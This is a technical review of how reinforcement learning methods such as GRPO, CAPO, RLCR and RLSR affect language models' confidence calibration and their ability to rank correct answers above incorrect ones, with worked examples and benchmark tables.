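The logistic loss also bounds how far AUC can fall short. If every answer is certain to be right or wrong, the share of pairs in the wrong order is at most the average loss divided by $\ln 2$. In the four-rollout example, the average loss is 0.63, which guarantees only that AUC is at least 0.09, while the actual AUC is 0.75. Like the guarantee for the squared penalty, this bound is useful only near the lowest possible loss.

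Checking only the final answer rewards lucky guesses and penalizes good reasoning that ends in a slip. To filter out such cases, CAPO also sets some advantages to zero, based on each response's perplexity under the original model, before reinforcement learning. It does this for correct responses with a perplexity above 2.5, which it treats as likely guesses, and for incorrect responses with a perplexity below 1.05, which it treats as nearly correct.

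This masking partly works against the new loss, which gives the most weight to correct answers with high perplexity and incorrect answers with low perplexity. In the example, the correct answer with a perplexity of 2.46 has the largest positive advantage, but CAPO would mask it if the original model gave it a perplexity of 2.6. The mask limits the correction to moderate errors, on the assumption that extreme ones are due more to the checker than to the model's confidence.

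### Results on mathematics

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They then sampled 16 responses to each question in six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH 500, AMC 2023, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They calculated AUC separately for each question's responses, then averaged it over questions. Besides GRPO, they tested GSPO, which applies GRPO's updates to whole responses instead of single tokens, and three existing methods for limiting GRPO's overconfidence.

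During training, AUC fell under GRPO and GSPO and rose under CAPO, which ended with a higher AUC than either on all six benchmarks. The largest gains that Wang and colleagues highlight were on AIME 2025. The 1.5B model's AUC there was 0.78 under CAPO and 0.63 under GRPO. The 7B model's AUC was 0.79 under CAPO and 0.54 under GRPO, which is barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

These figures come from few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and a problem has an AUC only if its 16 responses include both correct and incorrect ones. The gains on the other benchmarks and the steady change during training make a chance result less likely.

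CAPO improved AUC while keeping accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. It was the most accurate method on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva. The three earlier remedies improved AUC less, and none kept accuracy consistently high. SimKO, one of the three, was about 12 percentage points less accurate than GRPO on AMC 2023.

In a test of selective prediction, CAPO was more accurate than the other methods when each answered the same share of questions. SimKO ranked its answers well enough to do well when it answered few questions, but its accuracy fell sharply as it answered more. GRPO was about as accurate as CAPO when it answered every question, but its accuracy improved less when it abstained from some.

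Wang and colleagues also used confidence to choose among 16 responses. Each response votes for its final answer with a weight of one divided by its perplexity, and the answer with the largest total wins. Accuracy over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was:

| Model | CAPO | GRPO | GSPO | CoDaPO | CDE | SimKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.3% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 11.7% |
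| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.3% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

CAPO leads GRPO by five percentage points for both models, or about three of the 60 problems in the two competitions. Better ranking may not account for the whole lead. Responses with perplexities of 1.2 and 1.5 get weights of 0.83 and 0.67 in the vote, so the result often depends more on how many responses agree than on their confidence. Without a plain majority vote for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the lead came from the weights and how much from CAPO producing more correct responses.

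In ablations, adding the mask to GRPO without the logistic loss didn't improve AUC, so the loss is necessary for the better ranking. Removing the mask from CAPO made the model's outputs increasingly random, and accuracy stalled or fell. Temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 gave similar results, as did a stricter mask with limits of 1.25 and 2.1.

None of these tests isolates consistency as the reason for CAPO's success. Unlike the linear loss, the logistic loss is consistent, but it also gives more weight to badly ordered pairs, and that alone could explain the success. The hinge loss would be an interesting comparison, since it is inconsistent in general but also stops rewarding gaps that are already wide.

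The experiments also cover only two models from one family, both tested only on mathematical tasks. The only confidence score is perplexity, which CAPO trains directly. The experiments don't show whether a model trained with CAPO would also state higher percentages for its correct answers, or whether the method works for factual questions. Wang and colleagues list other kinds of reasoning as untested.

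### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also spoil the ranking. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict uncertain events, such as the outcome of a biological experiment. The model states a probability $\hat p$ and earns the same logarithmic reward as in *Rewarding Doubt*, $\ln\hat p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. Honest probabilities earn the most on average under this reward, but not once GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

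Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the rollouts in a group state 0.7 and the other half 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.11, so stating 0.9 has an advantage of about +0.13. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −1.20 and −2.30, and stating 0.9 has an advantage of about −0.55. Averaged over the two outcomes, 0.9 has an advantage of

$$0.7\times0.13-0.3\times0.55\approx-0.08,$$

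so training correctly makes it less common. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, and training now favors 0.9 over the true probability. The division has shrunk the large penalty for overconfidence to the same size as the small reward for it.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". Under GRPO, the predictions moved to the lowest available probability for categories where that chance was below 50%, and to the highest where it was above. For a more realistic test, they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a cell.

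| Training | Artificial data: ECE | Artificial data: AUC | Gene data: ECE | Gene data: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division. Two other algorithms that don't use it, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

Ties can account for the loss of AUC on the artificial data, where GRPO merged 20 probabilities into two without putting categories in the wrong order. If the categories' true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest attainable AUC is about 0.83. A model that only separates chances above 50% from those below gets exactly 0.75, as GRPO did.

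The division can't explain the fall that Wang and colleagues observed, because they had already removed it from their GRPO baseline. Bereket and Leskovec's experiments also don't train on correctness alone, because they reward stated probabilities. When every mark is 0 or 1, the division multiplies all advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

The division does change how much each question counts. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a question. According to Li, Lin and colleagues, the average gap between correct and incorrect rollouts has a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. For a group with seven correct rollouts out of eight, these weights are 66% and 44% of an evenly split group's weight, which matches the earlier figures.

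In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues therefore criticize GRPO for neglecting very easy and very hard questions, while *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* criticizes the division for giving them too much weight. The two analyses agree on the mathematics but measure weight in different units. *DisCO* measures it per unit of gap in log-probability. The other paper measures it per unit of improvement in the success rate, which gives $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and 1 without it. Widening the gap by the same amount improves the success rate less on very easy and very hard questions, so these questions can have a small weight per unit of gap but a large weight per unit of improvement.

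By either measure, removing the division reduces the relative weight of easy questions. Wang and colleagues removed it and AUC still fell, so the extra weight the division gives easy questions can't be the cause.

### What other training studies found

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, can improve both the ranking and the scale. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared it with GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a less preferred answer. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

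| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In these averages, GRPO left AUC unchanged and improved ECE, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that GRPO, like DPO, made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, although confidence was still too high. On individual tasks, GRPO raised AUC in all three cases where the model judged its own answer, for example from 0.829 to 0.869 on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.700 on classifying news articles.

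According to Xie and colleagues, the starting model in this comparison had already gone through GRPO, so the baseline already includes any damage that training did to the ranking. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The GRPO result therefore shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, some of it on self-assessment, rather than that of rewarding only correct answers from the start.

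DPO's lower AUC is relevant to CAPO because DPO also uses a logistic loss on pairs. However, DPO's loss compares total log-probabilities relative to the starting model, while Xie and colleagues measured the probabilities of labels and of "Yes". A consistent loss guarantees a better ranking only for the score it trains, and the ranking that got worse used a different score.

The clearest evidence that training on correctness doesn't generally spoil the ranking comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with rewards for correctness, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities. Their confidence score measures how concentrated the model's predictions are on a few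 possible next tokens.

They measured this score before the model began to reason, to see whether it predicted which questions the model would solve. They also measured it over finished responses and took a majority vote among the most confident 10%. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | AUC before reasoning | Vote among all responses | Vote among the most confident 10% |
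|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, keeping only the most confident responses raised voting accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. This filtering made almost no difference for the starting model and lowered accuracy after the other two kinds of training. Voting accuracy is not AUC, but these results suggest that GRPO made confidence in finished responses more useful for choosing among them. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for perplexity. The difference could come from the confidence score, the starting model or the training data.

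GRPO left information about difficulty in the score taken before reasoning, but reversed its direction. The result of 0.320 is far below chance, yet treating low scores as high confidence would give 0.680, better than any other model in the table. Someone who kept using the score as before would send the wrong questions to a larger model.

A similar problem affects confidence estimators fitted before reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted six estimators to a base model, then applied them after reinforcement learning had trained the model to act over several steps. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, four became clearly worse. The AUC of one of these, CCPS, fell from 0.745 to 0.491. A fifth estimator's AUC hardly changed, and that of the sixth, P(Sufficient), rose from 0.627 to 0.689. The estimators that relied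 most on the details of how the model worked through a task declined most, because training had changed those details. Refitting them on the trained model might recover some of the loss.

Stated confidence can also become too coarse to rank many answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained by RLVR stated only four different confidence values on one set of mathematics problems.

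Much of the other evidence against post-training concerns the scale of confidence, not its order. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that instruction tuning and the usual chat format together raised the ECE of answer probabilities by an average of 15.8 percentage points across six open models, and the Brier score also got worse. Both measures can worsen without the order changing, so these results can't show whether training spoils the ranking.

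### How well current models rank their answers

The studies below give AUC figures for the frontier models of 2026, but only for stated confidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on 226 questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images. Each model gave its confidence together with its answer.

| Model | AUC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Share of runs with confidence of at least 0.9 |
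|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 41.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 20.6% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra rank their answers about equally well but use very different parts of the confidence scale. A threshold of 0.9 would accept almost half of Astra's answers, of which 98.9% were right, but hardly any of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5's stated confidence was too low, since it was right 79% of the time even in the low-confidence band.

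How well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its incorrect ones varies as much by task as by model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of 0.806, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765 and GPT-5.4 0.649, but GPT-5.4's AUC ranged from 0.539 to 0.818 across subject areas. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model, reached 0.793, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

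Ranking answers by confidence was harder for smaller commercial models in mathematics, the subject of most training experiments. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the average AUC on three mathematics benchmarks was 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model trained to estimate its confidence reached 0.878.

High accuracy makes AUC hard to measure. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.919 but got only about six of 108 questions wrong, so ranking a few of those mistakes differently could change the figure considerably. GPT-5.5 performed too well on the same questions for the researchers to estimate its AUC.

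Some recent models still state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that search documents for answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its average stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over more of the scale.

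These studies compare finished models. None reports AUCs for the same frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether that training improved or damaged the ranking.

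## Does well-matched confidence select the right answers?

Someone who wants a model to answer only when it is likely to be right could train it with RLCR and accept answers above a chosen confidence. Luo and colleagues argue for training the model directly for selective prediction, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). In their experiments, RLSR was usually better than RLCR at selecting right answers, although its stated confidence was further from its accuracy. But their RLCR models look weaker than the original RLCR models, and their main measure mixes ranking with accuracy, so the results don't show that training for calibration is generally worse for selection.

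Luo and colleagues are right that absolute calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for perfect selection, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Systems A and B from the ten-answer example illustrate this. Luo and colleagues add that a model can be perfect at both calibration and selection only if it gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0. This is because right and wrong answers never share a confidence value in a perfect ranking, so accuracy at each value is either 100% or 0%, and calibrated confidence has to match it.

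Real models are unlikely to reach this point, so Luo and colleagues see a practical tension between calibration and selection. But a model that can't identify its correct answers with certainty can't rank its answers perfectly either. Its best possible ranking follows each answer's true chance of being right, and using those chances as confidence scores would also make it perfectly calibrated. Only experiments can show whether training for calibration harms selection, or the reverse.

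### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that reduce overconfidence in image classifiers also help to find their mistakes. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

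| Training | AURC × 1000 | Excess over ideal order × 1000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.9 | 7.9 | 0.908 |
| Focal loss | 10.7 | 8.3 | 0.907 |
| Mixup | 15.1 | 13.3 | 0.869 |
| Label smoothing | 24.5 | 22.6 | 0.819 |

Lower accuracy doesn't explain the damage, because AUC and the excess AURC also got worse. With mixup, the network made slightly fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tried five such training methods on four networks, and none had a higher average AUC on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training. Some measures did improve. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, the 110-layer network accepted 41% of its wrong answers with mixup, compared with 45% without it.

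*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found similar harm on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that, with suitable techniques, calibration can help detect mistakes in certain tasks.

According to Zhu and colleagues, these methods often reduce overconfidence simply by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Matching the average is a weaker aim than RLCR's. Ordinary training of image classifiers already uses a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule. Label smoothing and mixup change the targets of that penalty, so the harm came from altering a proper scoring rule, not from adding one as RLCR does.

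Zhu and colleagues also improved calibration and ranking together, so the two goals don't have to conflict. They did this by looking for "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect its performance.

### Turning AURC into a reward

Luo and colleagues describe RLSR as the first method to align language models with selective prediction. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced SelectLLM, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning. RLSR differs in using reinforcement learning with a reward derived from AURC.

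A wrong answer raises the error rate at every level of coverage that includes it, so a confident mistake counts more often in AURC than a hesitant one. Suppose the $j$-th most confident of $N$ answers is wrong. It adds $1/j$ to the error rate among the top $j$ answers, $1/(j+1)$ among the top $j+1$, and so on down to $1/N$ among all of them. Counting ranks from the bottom, so that the least confident answer has rank 1 and the most confident has rank $N$, an answer of rank $r$ has the weight

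$$\alpha_r=\frac1N+\frac1{N-1}+\dots+\frac1{N-r+1}.$$

AURC is the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by $N$. For four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08.

The obvious reward would be $-\alpha_r$ for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Luo and colleagues object that the model would then learn nothing from its right answers, and that a confident right answer would earn no more than a lucky guess. They instead use a signed version, which they call lifted AURC. A right answer earns $+\alpha_r$ and a wrong one $-\alpha_r$. The weights in a pool always add up to $N$, so the average reward is

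$$1-2\,\mathrm{AURC},$$

and the order with the lowest AURC also has the highest average reward.

AURC depends on the order of all answers in a dataset, but each training step uses only a small batch. RLSR approximates the full order by ranking all rollouts in the batch together. In the main experiments, a batch contained 1,536 rollouts, 32 for each of 48 questions. GRPO then compares each rollout's reward with the average for its own question. Luo and colleagues leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, though including it made little difference.

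For example, take a batch of two questions with two rollouts each:

| Question | Confidence | Mark | Weight | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Right | 2.08 | +2.08 | +1.33 |
| 1 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.58 | −0.58 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Wrong | 1.08 | −1.08 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.42 |

Adding answers from most to least confident gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average to an AURC of 0.479. The weights of the three wrong answers add up to 1.92, and dividing by four gives the same figure.

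Both answers to question 2 are wrong, so the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO with a reward for correctness alone. RLSR makes the less confident wrong answer more likely and the more confident one less likely. It can therefore reduce confidence on questions the model never solves, unlike a loss that only compares right answers with wrong ones.

The weights rise steeply near the top of the confidence ranking. In a batch of 1,536, the most confident answer has a weight of about 7.9, an answer in the middle about 0.69 and the least confident one less than 0.001. Luo and colleagues consider this sensible because the most confident answers stay in use even under a strict threshold.

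### The best confidence for a single answer

Luo and colleagues don't work out which confidence their reward favors for a single answer, but their formula implies it. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and rank $r$, its expected reward is

$$p\,\alpha_r-(1-p)\,\alpha_r=(2p-1)\,\alpha_r.$$

If the other answers' confidence is held fixed, an answer's expected score is highest at the top confidence rank when its probability $p$ of being correct is above 50%, and at the bottom rank when $p$ is below 50%. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct and one with a 95% chance therefore both score highest at the top rank.

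The average reward for the whole batch favors the right order. Suppose that, of four answers, the one ranked first has a 95% chance of being correct and the one ranked second has a 60% chance. If they swap places, the 60% answer gains 0.2 on average and the 95% answer loses 0.9, so the batch loses 0.7. But GRPO scores each rollout mainly by its own reward, so the 95% answer's loss has little effect on the update that raises the 60% answer's confidence.

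A model that followed this incentive completely would state only two values, a high one for answers more likely right than wrong and a low one for the rest. It couldn't rank an answer with a 95% chance of being right above one with a 60% chance. RLCR's squared penalty favors a confidence of 0.95 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

The same calculation gives another reason for lifting AURC. With the unlifted reward, the expected value is $-(1-p)\,\alpha_r$, which is highest at the bottom rank for every answer that might be wrong, so the model would gain by stating the lowest confidence for everything. In a small test on 6,000 HotPotQA questions, the lifted reward produced a wider gap between the average confidence of right and wrong answers.

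The confidence values from the main experiment only partly fit the incentive. Luo and colleagues compared three trained models on the HotPotQA questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. RLVR here means training on correctness alone.

| Average confidence | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When right | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

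RLSR's confidence in its right answers is near the top of the scale, as expected from the incentive. Its confidence in wrong answers averages 0.52, which could come from many middling values or from a mixture of very high and very low ones. A wide gap between the two averages therefore doesn't prove that right answers rank above wrong ones. A wide gap isn't necessary either, because System B has a perfect order with a gap of only 0.04.

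On HotPotQA, RLSR's accuracy rose with confidence even among its more confident answers. It was right on 55.2% of the most confident half, 68.0% of the top quarter and 76.0% of the top tenth. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the same model's accuracy was 67.3% for both the top quarter and the top tenth, which suggests that at least a quarter of its answers shared the highest confidence. The RLVR model showed the same pattern on MBPP, so RLSR's reward may not be the cause. Training lasted only about 420 updates, which may be too few for the incentive to have its full effect.

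### Results against RLCR

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotPotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs removed, or 15,000 mathematics problems from BigMath. They tested each model on datasets similar to its training data (in-domain) and on others (out-of-domain).

| Training data | Method | In-domain AURC | In-domain ECE | In-domain accuracy, top tenth | Out-of-domain AURC | Out-of-domain ECE |
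|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| HotPotQA | RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HotPotQA | RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| HotPotQA | RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| BigMath | No training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 58.9% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| BigMath | RLVR | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| BigMath | RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
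| BigMath | RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

(Luo and colleagues print RLSR's out-of-domain ECE after HotPotQA training as −0.28. ECE averages absolute gaps and can't be negative. Their figures for the six separate datasets average 0.28, so the minus sign is a misprint.)

RLSR has the lowest average AURC in every comparison, and RLCR has the lowest ECE. RLSR selects better but is less well calibrated, most clearly in the in-domain results after HotPotQA training. Its advantage in selection is smaller after training on mathematics. RLSR also has the lowest average AURC with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, after HotPotQA training.

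Results on some tests differ from the averages. RLSR's large lead in the most confident tenth comes from the HotPotQA test with missing paragraphs. That tenth contains only 50 answers, of which RLSR got 38 right and RLCR 24. On the ordinary HotPotQA questions, RLCR was slightly ahead, with 59 right answers out of 100 compared with 56 for RLSR, though RLSR led when each model gave more answers. After BigMath training, RLCR also did better on MATH-500, with an AURC of 0.33 compared with 0.36 for RLSR.

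The main figures use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Luo and colleagues repeated the HotPotQA comparison with some randomness in the responses, using five random seeds. In-domain AURC was 0.478 for RLSR, 0.509 for RLCR and 0.537 for RLVR. The reported margins of error don't overlap, but RLSR's lead over RLCR shrank from 0.07 to about 0.03. Only the sampled responses appear to differ between repetitions, so these results don't show how much the scores would change if the models were retrained.

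RLSR's lead over RLCR also depends on the grader. On four of the out-of-domain datasets, a small language model judged whether each answer was correct, and RLSR's AURC was 0.04 lower than RLCR's. The lead fell to 0.02 with a larger Qwen model as the grader and to 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b.

RLSR was also sensitive to the number of questions in a batch. Cutting it from 48 to 32 left in-domain AURC at 0.44 but raised out-of-domain AURC from 0.41 to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR. The increase came entirely from mathematics, where AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Luo and colleagues suspect that batches with fewer questions lead to more updates, which make the model forget some of its mathematics. A less accurate ranking within a smaller batch is an unlikely explanation, because the number of questions mattered even when the batch was fixed at 512 rollouts. Out-of-domain AURC was then 0.48 for 16 questions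 with 32 rollouts each, but 0.43 for 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Luo and colleagues did not test RLVR or RLCR with smaller batches.

Changing the confidence score reduced AURC more than changing the reward did. Luo and colleagues retrained RLCR and RLSR with two other scores and applied the same scores to the existing RLVR model. In-domain AURC after HotPotQA training was:

| Confidence score | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
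|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among eight responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

RLSR's advantage over RLCR disappears when the score is average log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. When the score was agreement among responses, a model trained only on correctness reached 0.37, better than RLSR with stated confidence. However, agreement requires eight responses per question, while stated confidence requires one.

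Yu and colleagues also found that the confidence stated by an RLCR-trained model ranked questions less reliably than a score based on the meaning of an RLVR-trained model's answers. Both the training method and the confidence score differ in this comparison, so we can't tell which caused the difference in reliability.

### How much of the gain is ranking?

AURC rewards accuracy as well as order. On a large test set with error rate $e$, randomly ordered answers have an expected AURC of $e$, while a perfect order has an AURC of

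$$e+(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time but ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 0.20, while a model that is right 40% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly has an AURC of about 0.23. A user who can abstain may still prefer the less accurate model, because it can answer 40% of the questions without a mistake.

Luo and colleagues' risk–coverage curves suggest that better ranking explains much of the improvement. When every model answers all questions, RLSR usually makes about as many mistakes as RLVR and RLCR, or slightly more, but its error rate drops faster as coverage falls. The researchers don't report AUC, which would measure ranking separately from accuracy. They discuss the gap between a model's AURC and that of a perfect ranking, but don't report it for their models.

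A comparison with the original RLCR experiment shows the effect of accuracy more clearly. Damani and colleagues used the same starting model and training data as Luo and colleagues, and the rewards for correctness and calibration rose together during training. Their model was right on 62.1% of the ordinary HotPotQA questions. On the same kind of test, Luo and colleagues' version of RLCR was right on only 59.0% of the tenth of answers it was most confident in.

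A model that is right 62.1% of the time has an expected AURC of about 0.38 if its answers are ordered randomly. The original RLCR model had an AUC of 0.69, so its AURC should have been lower than that. On these questions, Luo and colleagues report an AURC of 0.46 for their version of RLCR and 0.44 for RLSR.

The training settings may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues used the smallest possible version of LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. All three methods used the same settings, so the comparison is still informative. But it doesn't show that RLSR would select answers better than a stronger RLCR model, or that RLSR would keep its lead if both were trained under the original settings.

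### A test on medical questions

The MedQA test is closer to real use because it sets a target accuracy instead of averaging over all levels of coverage. The models trained on HotPotQA answered 57% to 59% of the medical questions correctly, and the target was 75%. Luo and colleagues set each model's threshold at the lowest confidence at which it met the target on a set of marked questions, then applied that threshold to new ones.

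| Measure | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Share of marked questions answered | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy on those marked questions | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Share of new questions answered | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy on those new questions | 72.2% | 78.9% |

The RLVR model never reached the target. Even among its answers with 100% confidence, only 66.6% were right.

The test on the new questions is too small to separate the two models' accuracies or to show that either model meets the target. Luo and colleagues emphasize that RLSR met the target and RLCR missed it, but RLSR's 3.0% of the 1,273 new questions is only about 38 answers, of which 30 were right, and RLCR's 1.4% is about 18, of which 13 were right. One more right answer among those 18 would have raised RLCR to 77.8%, above the target. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy run from roughly 64% to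 89% for RLSR and from 49% to 87% for RLCR.

RLSR's higher coverage is somewhat better evidence, since RLSR answered about twice as many questions as RLCR. However, each threshold depended on only about 38 marked answers for RLSR and 21 for RLCR. Either model would still leave at least 97% of the questions to doctors.

Luo and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the RLVR model's stated confidence. The fitted temperature was about 48, which compressed stated values between 0.5 and 1.0 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62. The answers' ranking by confidence did not change, so the most confident group contained the same answers and its accuracy stayed at 66.6%.

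This confirms that rescaling can't fix a poor ranking. It doesn't show that selection needs a new training reward, because Luo and colleagues rescaled only stated confidence. Agreement among eight responses ranked the same model's HotPotQA answers much better, and a user could rescale that score instead.

With any score, a threshold can meet the target on marked questions by chance and then miss it on new ones. If the true accuracy above the threshold were exactly 75%, 30 or more right answers out of 38 would be unsurprising. Only 34 or more would have a probability below 5%. Dong and a co-author (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address this problem with CIC, a method designed to control the risk of wrong answers. They report that, in tests with seven language models and several uncertainty scores, CIC consistently controlled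 this risk while still letting the models answer many questions.

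## Which answers should be compared with which?

RLSR ranks all the answers in a batch together, across questions, while CAPO compares only attempts at the same question. Both aim to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but a model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Other methods compare answers about clear images with answers about damaged ones, or early stages of a solution with later stages. Which comparison matters depends on how someone will use the confidence scores.

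### Two questions, opposite results

Suppose a model makes two attempts at an easy question and two at a hard one:

| Question | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Within each question, the correct answer has higher confidence than the incorrect one, so the AUC is 1 for both questions. Pooling the four answers gives four pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The pooled AUC is 0.75 because the correct answer has higher confidence in only three of these pairs. In the fourth, the incorrect answer to the easy question has a confidence of 0.90, while the correct answer to the hard question has a confidence of 0.30.

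A program that picks one attempt per question would choose the correct attempt both times. But suppose a hospital gets one answer to each question and has time to check only one. If its answer to the easy question is wrong and its answer to the hard one is right, it will check the right answer and accept the wrong one.

The opposite happens when confidence reflects only the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions, solving one nine times and the other once. It gives every attempt the success rate for its question, 0.9 or 0.1, so its absolute calibration is perfect. There are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. In 81 of them, a right attempt at the easier question ranks above a wrong attempt at the harder one. In another 18, both attempts are at the same question, so they tie. In the last pair, the wrong attempt ranks higher. Counting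 each tie as half, the pooled AUC is $(81+9)/100=0.90$, but the AUC within each question is 0.5. These scores would work well for the hospital, but the program choosing among attempts would do no better with them than by picking at random.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use almost the same example to argue for measuring the two abilities separately. Different uses need different orders:

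| Use of confidence | What has to be in the right order |
|---|---|
| Choosing among attempts at a question | Attempts at the same question |
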